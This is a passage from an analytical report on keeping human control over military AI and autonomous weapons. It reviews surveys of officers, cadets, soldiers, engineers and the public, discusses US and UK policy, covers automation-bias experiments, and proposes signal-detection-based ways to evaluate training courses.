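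Finnish officers gave Russia's use of AI as a reason to use it themselves, whereas the American officers' trust didn't depend on which other countries had the technology. These results are compatible, because a rival's weapon gives an army a reason to want its own but doesn't make the army's own weapon more reliable. Turunen and Keinonen conclude that a small nation can't risk "moral superiority" that helps its enemy. They end by quoting General MacArthur's statement that there is no substitute for victory, from the speech he gave to Congress after Truman dismissed him.

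### Australia: who would deploy with a robot

The largest and oldest military survey covered more than 800 officer cadets and midshipmen at the Australian Defence Force Academy in early 2019. Nearly all were aged 18 to 24. Galliott and Wyatt (2020), in *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, asked them whether they would deploy on a combat mission in a team that included robots with four different levels of independence.

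Only 3.3 per cent were unwilling or somewhat unwilling when a human controlled every function, and 6 per cent when the robot could perform some programmed functions by itself. When the robot could make programmed decisions about using force in a defined area, 51.7 per cent were still willing or somewhat willing. Opposition was strongest to a robot that met common definitions of an autonomous weapon.

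Galliott and Wyatt conclude that a "significant majority" would refuse to deploy with the most independent robot, but their own figures don't support this. The unwilling or somewhat unwilling made up 48.2 per cent of army cadets, 50 per cent of air force cadets and 41.9 per cent of navy midshipmen. Weighted by each service's share of the sample, that is

0.45 × 48.2 + 0.33 × 50 + 0.22 × 41.9 ≈ 47 per cent.

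Only 13.2 per cent of these cadets said they were fully willing, so they were uneasy. But most of the class did not refuse.

Willingness to deploy alongside a robot is also an odd measure of support for human control. A cadet may refuse to deploy with one because she thinks a machine shouldn't decide whom to kill, or because she is afraid it will shoot her. The cadets' views on risks suggest that safety mattered a great deal to them. More than 86 per cent rated targeting accuracy as important and 83 per cent rated safety as important, compared with 75.5 per cent for loss of human control and 59.4 per cent for accountability.

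The cadets therefore cared noticeably more about whether people kept control of a decision than about whether anyone could answer for it. Galliott and Wyatt suggest that they worried more about a machine going out of control than about who would take the blame. A course on human control for such cadets could spend less time on runaway robots, which already worry them, and more on the harder case in which a weapon works as its designers intended but kills the wrong people, and nobody can explain why.

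The cadets of 2019 are now junior officers and have watched several years of drone warfare in Ukraine, so their opinions may have changed a lot since. Galliott and Wyatt also found that some cadets were reluctant to accept systems whose descriptions fit equipment the Australian military already used, perhaps because the questionnaire called it a robot. A new survey would do better to describe what the weapon does and who can stop it.

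### What soldiers told the engineers

The US Army's armaments laboratory surveyed more than 130 soldiers, most of them American, between December 2023 and September 2024. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025, *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems*) used four questionnaires, some given out after field exercises. They wanted to guide engineers rather than measure professional norms, so they asked what soldiers would be willing to use and under what conditions.

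Some soldiers said they would never use a lethal autonomous weapon. Others would use one only if a person supervised it, gave permission or pulled the trigger, and a few would let AI identify, target and attack. The paper doesn't say how many held each view. Soldiers were generally more comfortable with AI for surveillance and for detecting targets than for attacks.

Two questionnaires asked how confident an AI would have to be before soldiers acted on its report. The average answer was 70 to 80 per cent. In written answers to another questionnaire, soldiers wanted at least 90 per cent accuracy in telling friend from foe, and some demanded 100 per cent for civilians and friendly forces. These answers are hard to reconcile, because if an AI's confidence figures are correct, a soldier who acts whenever it reports 80 per cent confidence will be wrong one time in five. The confidence questions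 covered several steps before an attack, so the soldiers may have meant that 80 per cent was enough to start tracking a target. Only 22 people answered one of the confidence questionnaires and ten the other, so the averages are weak evidence.

Soldiers also wanted emergency stops, explanations of how the system reached its conclusions, and independent test results. Mezzacappa and colleagues point out that these requests fit both the Pentagon's directive and the idea of meaningful human control. But soldiers want a stop button on any dangerous machine, so the requests don't prove that they would insist on controlling an autonomous weapon once it had worked well for a month. The requests would still help engineers build a weapon that people can control.

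### Engineers who won't work on weapons

Researchers know much less about engineers. The best-known evidence of their views is a protest at Google. The Pentagon created Project Maven in April 2017 to speed up its use of big data and machine learning, according to the Belfer Center at Harvard. Google helped develop software that picked out objects in drone video for the project. In the spring of 2018, more than 3,000 employees signed a letter saying that Google "should not be in the business of war". The company announced in June that it would not renew the contract, and promised not to develop AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025.

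Roughly 4 per cent of the people who worked for Google's parent company signed the letter. The other 96 per cent may have disagreed, not cared, or worried about their jobs. And the letter was about whether to work for the military at all, which is a different matter from human control. An engineer's willingness to do military work doesn't show what they think about how a drone's display should warn its operator.

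Surveys from the same period found less hostility than the protest suggested. In a 2020 report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Aiken, Kagan and Page found that most of the American AI professionals they surveyed were positive or neutral about working on Pentagon-funded projects. They were more willing when the project had a humanitarian purpose. RAND's *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence*, from 2022, found that software engineers were comfortable with many military uses of AI, but that about a third of those at three large Silicon Valley companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses.

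AI researchers were more strongly opposed. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues reported a survey of people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. More than half strongly opposed research on lethal autonomous weapons, and far fewer strongly opposed research on military logistics. Academics can turn down defence work more easily than engineers at a contractor can, which may explain part of the difference, but the surveys also asked different questions.

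All three surveys came out before ChatGPT and the Pentagon's current AI strategy, and there doesn't seem to be a more recent survey of the same kind. Like the Australian survey, they are now out of date. They also measured comfort with military work or opposition to a type of weapon, not whether engineers think a person must decide on each attack.

Refusals to work on autonomous weapons can make the problem of human control worse. Suppose 100 of the 300 engineers on a targeting system are uneasy about lethal AI. If half of the uneasy engineers transfer to other projects, 50 of the remaining 250 are uneasy, so their share falls from 33 to 20 per cent although nobody has changed his mind. The people most likely to object if someone hid a warning may be those who left. The same selection problem makes it hard to judge a military academy by its graduates. Engineers are not obliged to build weapons,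 but an evaluator who surveys a weapons team should also find out who left it and why.

The dispute of early 2026 between Anthropic and the Pentagon concerned autonomous weapons more directly. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) describes it as a public conflict over restrictions the company wanted to place on military uses of its systems. Anthropic's refusal to drop its safeguards shows its leaders' position, but not what its engineers believed. Engineers who support such restrictions may be more likely to join a company that has them, so even unanimous support among its staff would be weak evidence of what engineers elsewhere think.

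Simmons-Edler, Dong and colleagues, including Lushenko, argue in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) that governments should set the rules. As the title indicates, they want to protect AI research as well as regulate weapons. Protecting research is a legitimate interest, but wanting to do so is different from believing that a person should be responsible for every attack.

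### Do engineers have a professional norm?

The code of ethics of the American National Society of Professional Engineers tells members to put the safety, health and welfare of the public first. The 2018 code of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main society for computer scientists, tells members to avoid harm, but accepts that harm is sometimes an intended part of a system. In that case, the people responsible must make sure the harm is ethically justified. An engineer can therefore build a missile without breaking this code if the harm is justified. The code doesn't specify who should judge that, or whether a person has to approve each attack.

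The greater difference between engineers and officers is in how their codes are enforced. An officer takes an oath, works for a single employer and can face a court martial. A state board can take away the licence of a civil engineer who signs off on an unsafe bridge, but most American engineers in industry don't need a licence. The United States introduced a licensing exam for software engineers in 2013 and dropped it in 2019 because hardly anyone took it. The ACM can expel a member, but many programmers never join. Many Canadian engineers accept a formal obligation at a private ceremony where they receive an iron ring, but no commander or court enforces it.

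A professional norm also depends on what colleagues expect of one another. The protest at Google shows that some engineers have such expectations, but engineers don't agree on them. Even officers who privately reject civilian control know their profession's official position on it. Software engineers have no equivalent position on autonomous weapons, so when a company changes its policy, as Google did, its engineers may have no other standard to appeal to.

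Because of this disagreement, engineers have no approved answer to give. Researchers who ask them directly may therefore get more honest replies than they would from officers, provided the engineers' employers can't see the replies.

### What engineering ethics courses achieve

Companies and universities have little good evidence on how to create such a norm. In 2018, Hess and Fore reviewed 26 articles on American engineering ethics courses. The courses mostly used ethics codes, case studies and discussion, much as military schools do. But the courses' aims and ways of measuring success differed so much that the reviewers declined to name a best method.

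Just giving engineers a code of ethics, as a contractor might by posting one on its intranet, seems to have little effect on their decisions. In an experiment published in 2018, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers ethical dilemmas from software work. They told some participants to consider the ACM code, which made no observable difference to their decisions. If half of the 168 participants received the instruction, the margin of error for the difference between the groups on a yes-or-no question would be about 15 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Participants also spent only a few minutes with the code, so the result may not apply to a course.

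Years of technical education may even work against such a norm. The sociologist Erin Cech followed students from four American engineering programmes and reported in 2014 that they came to care less about public welfare and about their professional and ethical responsibilities as their education went on. Some of this may be ordinary ageing, but cadets at West Point came to care more about protecting civilians. The cadets spend four years being told constantly that they will be responsible for other people's lives, while engineering students can spend those years learning that ethics is a separate and rather minor subject.

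A ten-minute discussion in a design review might therefore teach weapons engineers more about human control than a course on moral philosophy. The lead engineer could ask who will see a particular warning and what that person can do about it. Nobody has tested this, but it would make human control part of their job.

### How the public compares

In January 2026, Jungherr and colleagues surveyed 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were on a scale from 1 to 7. The uses ranged from studying satellite images to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. People in every country rated the defence system lowest, but its average rating was below the midpoint of 4 only in Britain, where it was 3.89.

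This is the only survey here that measured belief in human control with its own set of questions. Respondents indicated, for example, how strongly they agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Those who agreed more strongly with such statements rated the autonomous defence system lower, but the belief that AI is good for society was about four times as strongly associated with these ratings. Opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions had almost no association with views of military AI in general.

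If officers think the same way, their answers about autonomous weapons could change because they have started using a helpful chatbot at work. A college that tests a course on human control should therefore ask a few extra questions about general attitudes to AI before and after the course.

| Survey | Who answered | What it measured | Views of the most autonomous system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lushenko, conjoint | About 100 American war college officers, 2023 | Trust | 0.59 out of 1, against 0.68 for shared control |
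| Lushenko, second experiment | Officers at the same colleges, 2023 | Trust and support | More support than trust on the battlefield |
| Turunen and Keinonen | 134 Finnish staff officers, 2023–25 | What AI may do, reliance on it, and reasons | Many wanted a human to stay responsible |
| Galliott and Wyatt | Over 800 Australian cadets, 2019 | Willingness to deploy alongside | About 47% unwilling |
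| Mezzacappa and colleagues | Over 130 soldiers, 2023–24 | Willingness to use, and conditions | From "never" to full acceptance |
| RAND | American software engineers, published 2022 | Comfort with military uses | About a third at three companies uncomfortable with lethal uses |
| Jungherr and colleagues | 9,000 members of the public, 2026 | Whether uses are appropriate, and belief in human control | Lowest-rated use in all nine countries |

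The British and American figures don't show that officers are more permissive than the public, because the surveys asked different questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the British public's 3.89 becomes 0.48, which is lower than the American officers' 0.59 for full autonomy. But the public judged whether a lethal system was appropriate, while the officers rated their trust in systems that were often harmless. In Australia, about 47 per cent of the cadets were reluctant to deploy with an autonomous weapon, and 59 per cent of civilians opposed such weapons in a 2019 poll for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. These figures aren't directly comparable either, because a person can oppose a weapon and still be willing to serve beside it.

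All the groups are more uneasy when a machine can kill without supervision, but for many people that unease depends on the circumstances. Galliott and Wyatt describe a 2016 study in which the American public's opposition to autonomous weapons fell from 48 to 27 per cent if the weapons protected American soldiers and worked better than remotely operated ones. The war college officers also trusted accurate systems more. Such unease could weaken quickly as weapons improve. Civilian control is less vulnerable to this, because getting better at planning wars doesn't give a general a more legitimate claim to overrule a president.

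### Questions for the next survey

None of these surveys measures how people would act if human control put them personally at a disadvantage. Researchers could test this better by asking an officer to imagine a weapon that identifies tanks more accurately than her lieutenants do, and an enemy whose weapons don't wait for approval. They could then ask whether she would still make a named person responsible for each attack, and how long a delay she would accept. If she dropped the requirement as soon as the weapon became more accurate, she had wanted reliability rather than human control.

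Surveys should ask engineers about their own work. For example, researchers could ask what an engineer would do if a manager wanted to hide a warning to meet a deadline, and whether colleagues would think less of someone who agreed to hide it. The second question measures whether engineers share a norm or only hold private opinions. These surveys also don't cover the officials who approve weapons for fielding as a separate group, though there are few enough of them that a researcher could interview most.

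The same officers should also answer questions about civilian control. An officer who quietly kept a strict supervision rule after the defense secretary had lawfully relaxed it would score very well on a survey about human control alone. If 60 per cent of a class accepted civilian control, 60 per cent accepted human control, and the two beliefs were unrelated, 36 per cent (0.6 × 0.6) would accept both. A much higher figure would suggest that the beliefs go together and that one course might strengthen both. A much lower figure would mean that many officers think they have to choose.

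## Training people to keep control of a weapon, and testing the result

Someone can give perfect answers to a survey about human control and still fail to stop a bad attack. To stop one, they need to know where the weapon goes wrong, believe that a person must decide, and be able to decide well in the seconds available. A course can teach any one of these without the other two.

A drone might often mistake tractors for armoured vehicles at dusk. An operator who has read the test report knows this, but may still approve every attack because he thinks the drone is right more often than he is. His commander may insist that a person approve each attack, but if she hasn't heard about the tractors, she may approve some attacks on farmers even when she takes care. A sergeant may be able to spot a tractor in four seconds despite a noisy radio, yet switch the drone to automatic on a quiet evening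 because she thinks checking is busywork.

Conviction is the easiest of the three to announce. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper's promise that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot. He added that AI can do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. Both statements may be true, but the added speed makes the promise harder to keep, because the people deciding may face far more targets in an hour.

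Knowledge and skill help an operator notice a problem, while conviction mostly makes him more ready to act on it. An afternoon lecture can cover knowledge and conviction, but skill probably takes many hours of practice at a realistic display.

### What the official rules require

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires the US armed services to certify that they have trained operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The services must also review the training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand what a system's autonomy can and can't do in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes with it. Before most autonomous weapons enter service, three senior officials must verify that the training, displays and doctrine have been shown to let people exercise such judgment.

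The directive doesn't define what counts as a demonstration. It sets no pass mark for operators and no interval for retesting them, so a service could certify a crew for watching a slide show or for catching 18 of 20 planted errors. It calls for curricula for the department's own weapons testers, but not for the engineers at the companies that build the weapons.

Another gap, which Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*, is that the directive covers weapons but not the separate software that analyses intelligence and recommends targets. It therefore doesn't require anyone to certify an officer who approves 80 targets a day from a computer's list, although she needs much the same judgment as a weapon's operator.

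The United States also developed the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024. The declaration is not legally binding, according to the Lieber Institute (2023). It says states should train both the people who use military AI and those who approve its use, and it names automation bias as a risk that training should reduce. But it calls only for people to "sufficiently understand" the systems, and it doesn't mention algorithm aversion, the opposite mistake of rejecting a machine's advice when it deserves trust.

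Britain's JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), describes the training in the most detail. It advises that users learn to calibrate their trust, relying on a system more in conditions where it works well and less where it doesn't. It also advises practice on "edge cases", unusual situations that strain the system and its users and make them fall back on other ways of working. JSP 936 uses "must" for compulsory actions and "should" for recommended ones. It calls practice on edge cases "essential", but none of its advice on training users uses "must", so a unit could probably ignore it without breaking the rules. Designers, however, must involve users in developing and testing a system, and must analyse which tasks belong to people and which to the AI, so that humans stay accountable for its effects.

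ExecutiveGov reports that the Department of War also plans to set common AI competencies for war college graduates, but the colleges will still need a way to test whether graduates have them.

### What training does to automation bias

Poor training can make automation bias worse. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) attribute the accidents partly to failures in Patriot's automated tracking and its system for telling friend from foe, and partly to an organisational habit of defaulting to the automated settings. According to the British military's summary of its Tornado inquiry, the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and had completed training that concentrated on recognising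 generic threats rather than false alarms.

The accidents suggest what better training should include, but they can't show how much it would have helped, because several things went wrong at once. Patriot would probably be exempt from the directive's review by three senior officials, which doesn't cover supervised systems that defend bases against missiles. The services would still have to certify Patriot's operators, but those officials wouldn't check the training.

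A course that taught only distrust of machines could be just as dangerous. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on automation bias in 2010 and concluded that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. But training might still reduce it. In a 2008 experiment, Manzey and two colleagues had 24 people run a simulated process-control system with an imperfect diagnostic aid. Exposure to the aid's failures during training made people check its advice more thoroughly later, though not thoroughly enough to remove the risk. The study was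 small, but it supports letting operators fall for planted errors during training instead of only warning them that errors happen.

Horowitz and Kahn ran a much larger experiment on the public, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. After advice from an AI, people who knew least about AI and had used it least changed their answer about 20 per cent of the time. The rate was 25 per cent for people with a moderate background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most extensive background.

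Horowitz and Kahn infer that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. If they are right, a two-hour introduction at a staff college could make officers overconfident too. But changing an answer after getting advice isn't always a mistake. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random, so a person who never changed an answer would have rejected good advice as well as bad. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in the practice rounds, when guessing would give 2.5, so many of them had little reason to trust their own judgement.

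In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets and compared their results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9 per cent. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice only, the rates were an estimated 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and AI background.

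Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training helped, but concede they can't prove it. Nobody assigned people to West Point at random, and the cadets answered three years after the public did. Cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent right in practice against the public's 52 per cent, though practice scores did not predict who followed wrong advice.

More encouragingly, cadets paid attention to how well tested their adviser was. They changed 8.5 per cent of their answers when they read that the AI or analyst had extensive testing and training, and 4.6 per cent when they read that testing was still under way. Members of the public changed almost the same share in both cases, 11.7 and 11.4 per cent.

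The study also reports that cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice about equally often, in roughly 45 per cent of trials, but this figure is probably too high. It rests on 516 cadet trials, which is about the number of all the easier rounds with AI advice:

236 cadets × 5 rounds × 0.44 ≈ 519.

The 516 therefore seem to include rounds where the advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who answered correctly and kept her answer after seeing the same one from the AI would then count as rejecting its advice.

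The experiment also couldn't test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alert. For example, an operator might fail to intervene when a drone doesn't flag a bus entering the target area.

The largest experiment on military personnel found the opposite of automation bias. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) used a replica of a real AI system that helps people choose targets. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when an attack risked high collateral damage. A researcher's article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) describes what appears to be the same study and reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI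 system.

Preferring the human source may be reasonable, since an intelligence officer may be more reliable than the AI. People who approve imaginary strikes in a study may also be more careful than an operator six hours into a shift. Features that explained the AI's recommendations reduced people's aversion to them and, according to the abstract, encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. But if the features only led people to approve more strikes of every kind, they would do as much harm as good. A useful explanation or course helps people tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

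### Better judgement or more caution?

In an invented example, an operator sees 100 recommended attacks, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. She then takes a course on human control and sees another 100 of equal difficulty.

| | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong attacks vetoed, out of 20 | 8 (40%) | 14 (70%) |
| Right attacks vetoed, out of 80 | 4 (5%) | 20 (25%) |
| Wrong attacks that go ahead | 12 | 6 |
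| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 84 | 74 |

A college that reported only the first row would call the course a success. The course looks less successful under signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed to study tasks such as watching a radar screen. The theory assumes that each recommendation makes the operator suspicious to some degree, and that wrong recommendations usually make her more suspicious than right ones. She vetoes a recommendation whenever her suspicion passes a threshold.

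If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong recommendations, sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations. An operator who can't tell right from wrong at all has a *d′* of 0. The formula is

*d′* = *z*(share of wrong attacks vetoed) − *z*(share of right attacks vetoed),

where *z* turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve. Half is 0, smaller shares are negative and larger ones positive. Before the course,

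*d′* = *z*(0.40) − *z*(0.05) = −0.253 − (−1.645) ≈ 1.39,

and afterwards

*d′* = *z*(0.70) − *z*(0.25) = 0.524 − (−0.674) ≈ 1.20.

Her sensitivity fell slightly. Her threshold, which is minus the average of the two *z* values, fell much further, from 0.95 to 0.08. Before the course she vetoed only when she was fairly sure that something was wrong, and now she vetoes on much slighter suspicion. The course made her more reluctant to approve attacks without making her better at telling wrong attacks from right ones. With her old sensitivity and the same 20 unnecessary vetoes, she would have caught about 15 wrong attacks rather than 14, so an order to veto when in doubt might have worked as well as the course.

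A commander may still want more reluctance. The change prevents six wrong attacks but also 16 right ones, or about 2.7 right attacks for each wrong one. That is worthwhile if a wrong attack could kill a family and a right one can wait until tomorrow, but not if the right attacks would have intercepted missiles heading for a ship.

One operator's results are also very uncertain. The margin of error on the change in *d′* is about 1.0, so chance could easily explain a fall of 0.19. Testing 50 equally able operators would reduce the margin to about 0.14. For one operator, the margin on the change in threshold is about 0.5, so the fall of 0.87 is probably real.

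The test also makes errors unrealistically common. Suppose that in service only one recommendation in 100 is wrong, and the operator still vetoes 70 per cent of the wrong ones and 25 per cent of the right ones. Out of 1,000 recommendations, she vetoes 7 of the 10 wrong ones and about 248 of the 990 right ones. Fewer than 3 per cent of her vetoes are justified, and her commander will probably stop taking them seriously. She may also catch fewer errors when they are rare. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems. The test should therefore include a long stretch with very few wrong recommendations.

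### Evaluating a course for operators and commanders

The Australian Army Research Centre's *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts* describes experiments with a suitable format. The research concerns AI that labels objects on a screen, and participants decided whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes. A service could evaluate its own course along similar lines:

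1. Before the course, the commander who will use the weapon states how many right attacks she would give up to stop one wrong attack.
2. Evaluators collect recommendations from the weapon's trials and sort them into three sets of equal difficulty. They must know which recommendations were wrong, and an attentive operator must be able to tell from the display. They also include some dangers that trigger no alert.
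3. They draw lots to decide which crews take the course first. The other crews spend the same hours on ordinary practice, because practice alone may improve their scores.
4. Every crew works through one set before the course, another just after it and the third six months later, in an order that varies at random. Crews do half of each set with plenty of time and half at operational speed, with radio traffic to handle.
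5. Evaluators calculate sensitivity and threshold separately, and compare the change in the trained crews with the change in the others.
6. To test knowledge, they describe ten situations, ask how often the weapon would make a mistake in each, and compare the answers with the trial records.
7. To test conviction, an instructor playing a superior waits until the weapon has gone an hour without an error, then suggests switching to automatic against the rules. Observers record what the crew does.

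Testing at both speeds helps separate knowledge from skill. A crew that scores well with a minute per target but badly with five seconds knows what to look for but can't find it fast enough. It needs more practice or fewer targets at once rather than another lecture on responsibility.

Commanders seldom veto single attacks, so they need a different test. Evaluators can give each commander a mission and the weapon's test report, then check whether the limits she sets on area, time and targets stay within the conditions the testers covered. Halfway through the mission, they can tell her that a market has opened nearby and see whether she changes the limits. The weapon should suit some missions and not others, so that a commander who always refuses to use it scores no better than one who always agrees.

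### Evaluating a course for engineers

Engineers contribute to human control through other people's decisions, so the best test of a course for engineers is whether operators make better decisions with what the engineers build. Evaluators could train a randomly chosen half of the design teams, then ask every team to design a warning for the same fault. Operators who don't know which teams took the course would work through the same recommendations with each display. If their sensitivity is higher with the trained teams' displays, the course has worked.

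The test requires many teams, because with only a few, one gifted designer could produce the whole difference. Few contractors have enough teams, so several companies would have to take part. The government could write the test into its contracts, since the directive already requires a demonstration, before most autonomous weapons enter service, that their displays support human judgment.

Evaluators can also survey the engineers confidentially, and read design review records to see whether anyone discussed how operators would use each warning.

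Britain already has material for such a course. The *JSP 936* discussion tool, made with the government's defence laboratory, Dstl, is meant to get project teams to discuss the Ministry of Defence's ethical principles for AI. A team could discuss every principle and still hide a warning in a submenu. To test whether the tool improves designs, the ministry could choose at random which teams use it first, then compare their displays with those of teams that haven't used it yet.

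### Signs that a course has failed

Some failures are visible without a full trial, from exercise logs and ordinary records.

| Sign | Likely explanation | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Vetoes rise but sensitivity doesn't | Operators learned to be suspicious but not what to look for | Practise on planted errors and give immediate feedback |
| Operators catch only the kinds of error they saw on the course | They memorised the examples | Test with faults they haven't seen |
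| Approvals take less time than reading the display would | Operators are clicking through | Cut the number of targets or shorten shifts |
| Crews pass the written test but accept the offer of automatic mode | They have the knowledge without the conviction | Have their own commanders lead the discussion |
| Commanders start to bypass the operators | Too many vetoes are wrong | Agree on an acceptable trade-off and retrain to it |
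| Engineers add more warnings and operators do no better | The new warnings distract from the important ones | Test each warning on operators before keeping it |

Neither high ratings from students nor a rise in the number of certified operators is evidence that a course works. If two different versions of the course fail to raise sensitivity, the problem is probably the display or the pace of attacks. The officials who approve weapons should then send the system back to its designers instead of ordering a third course.
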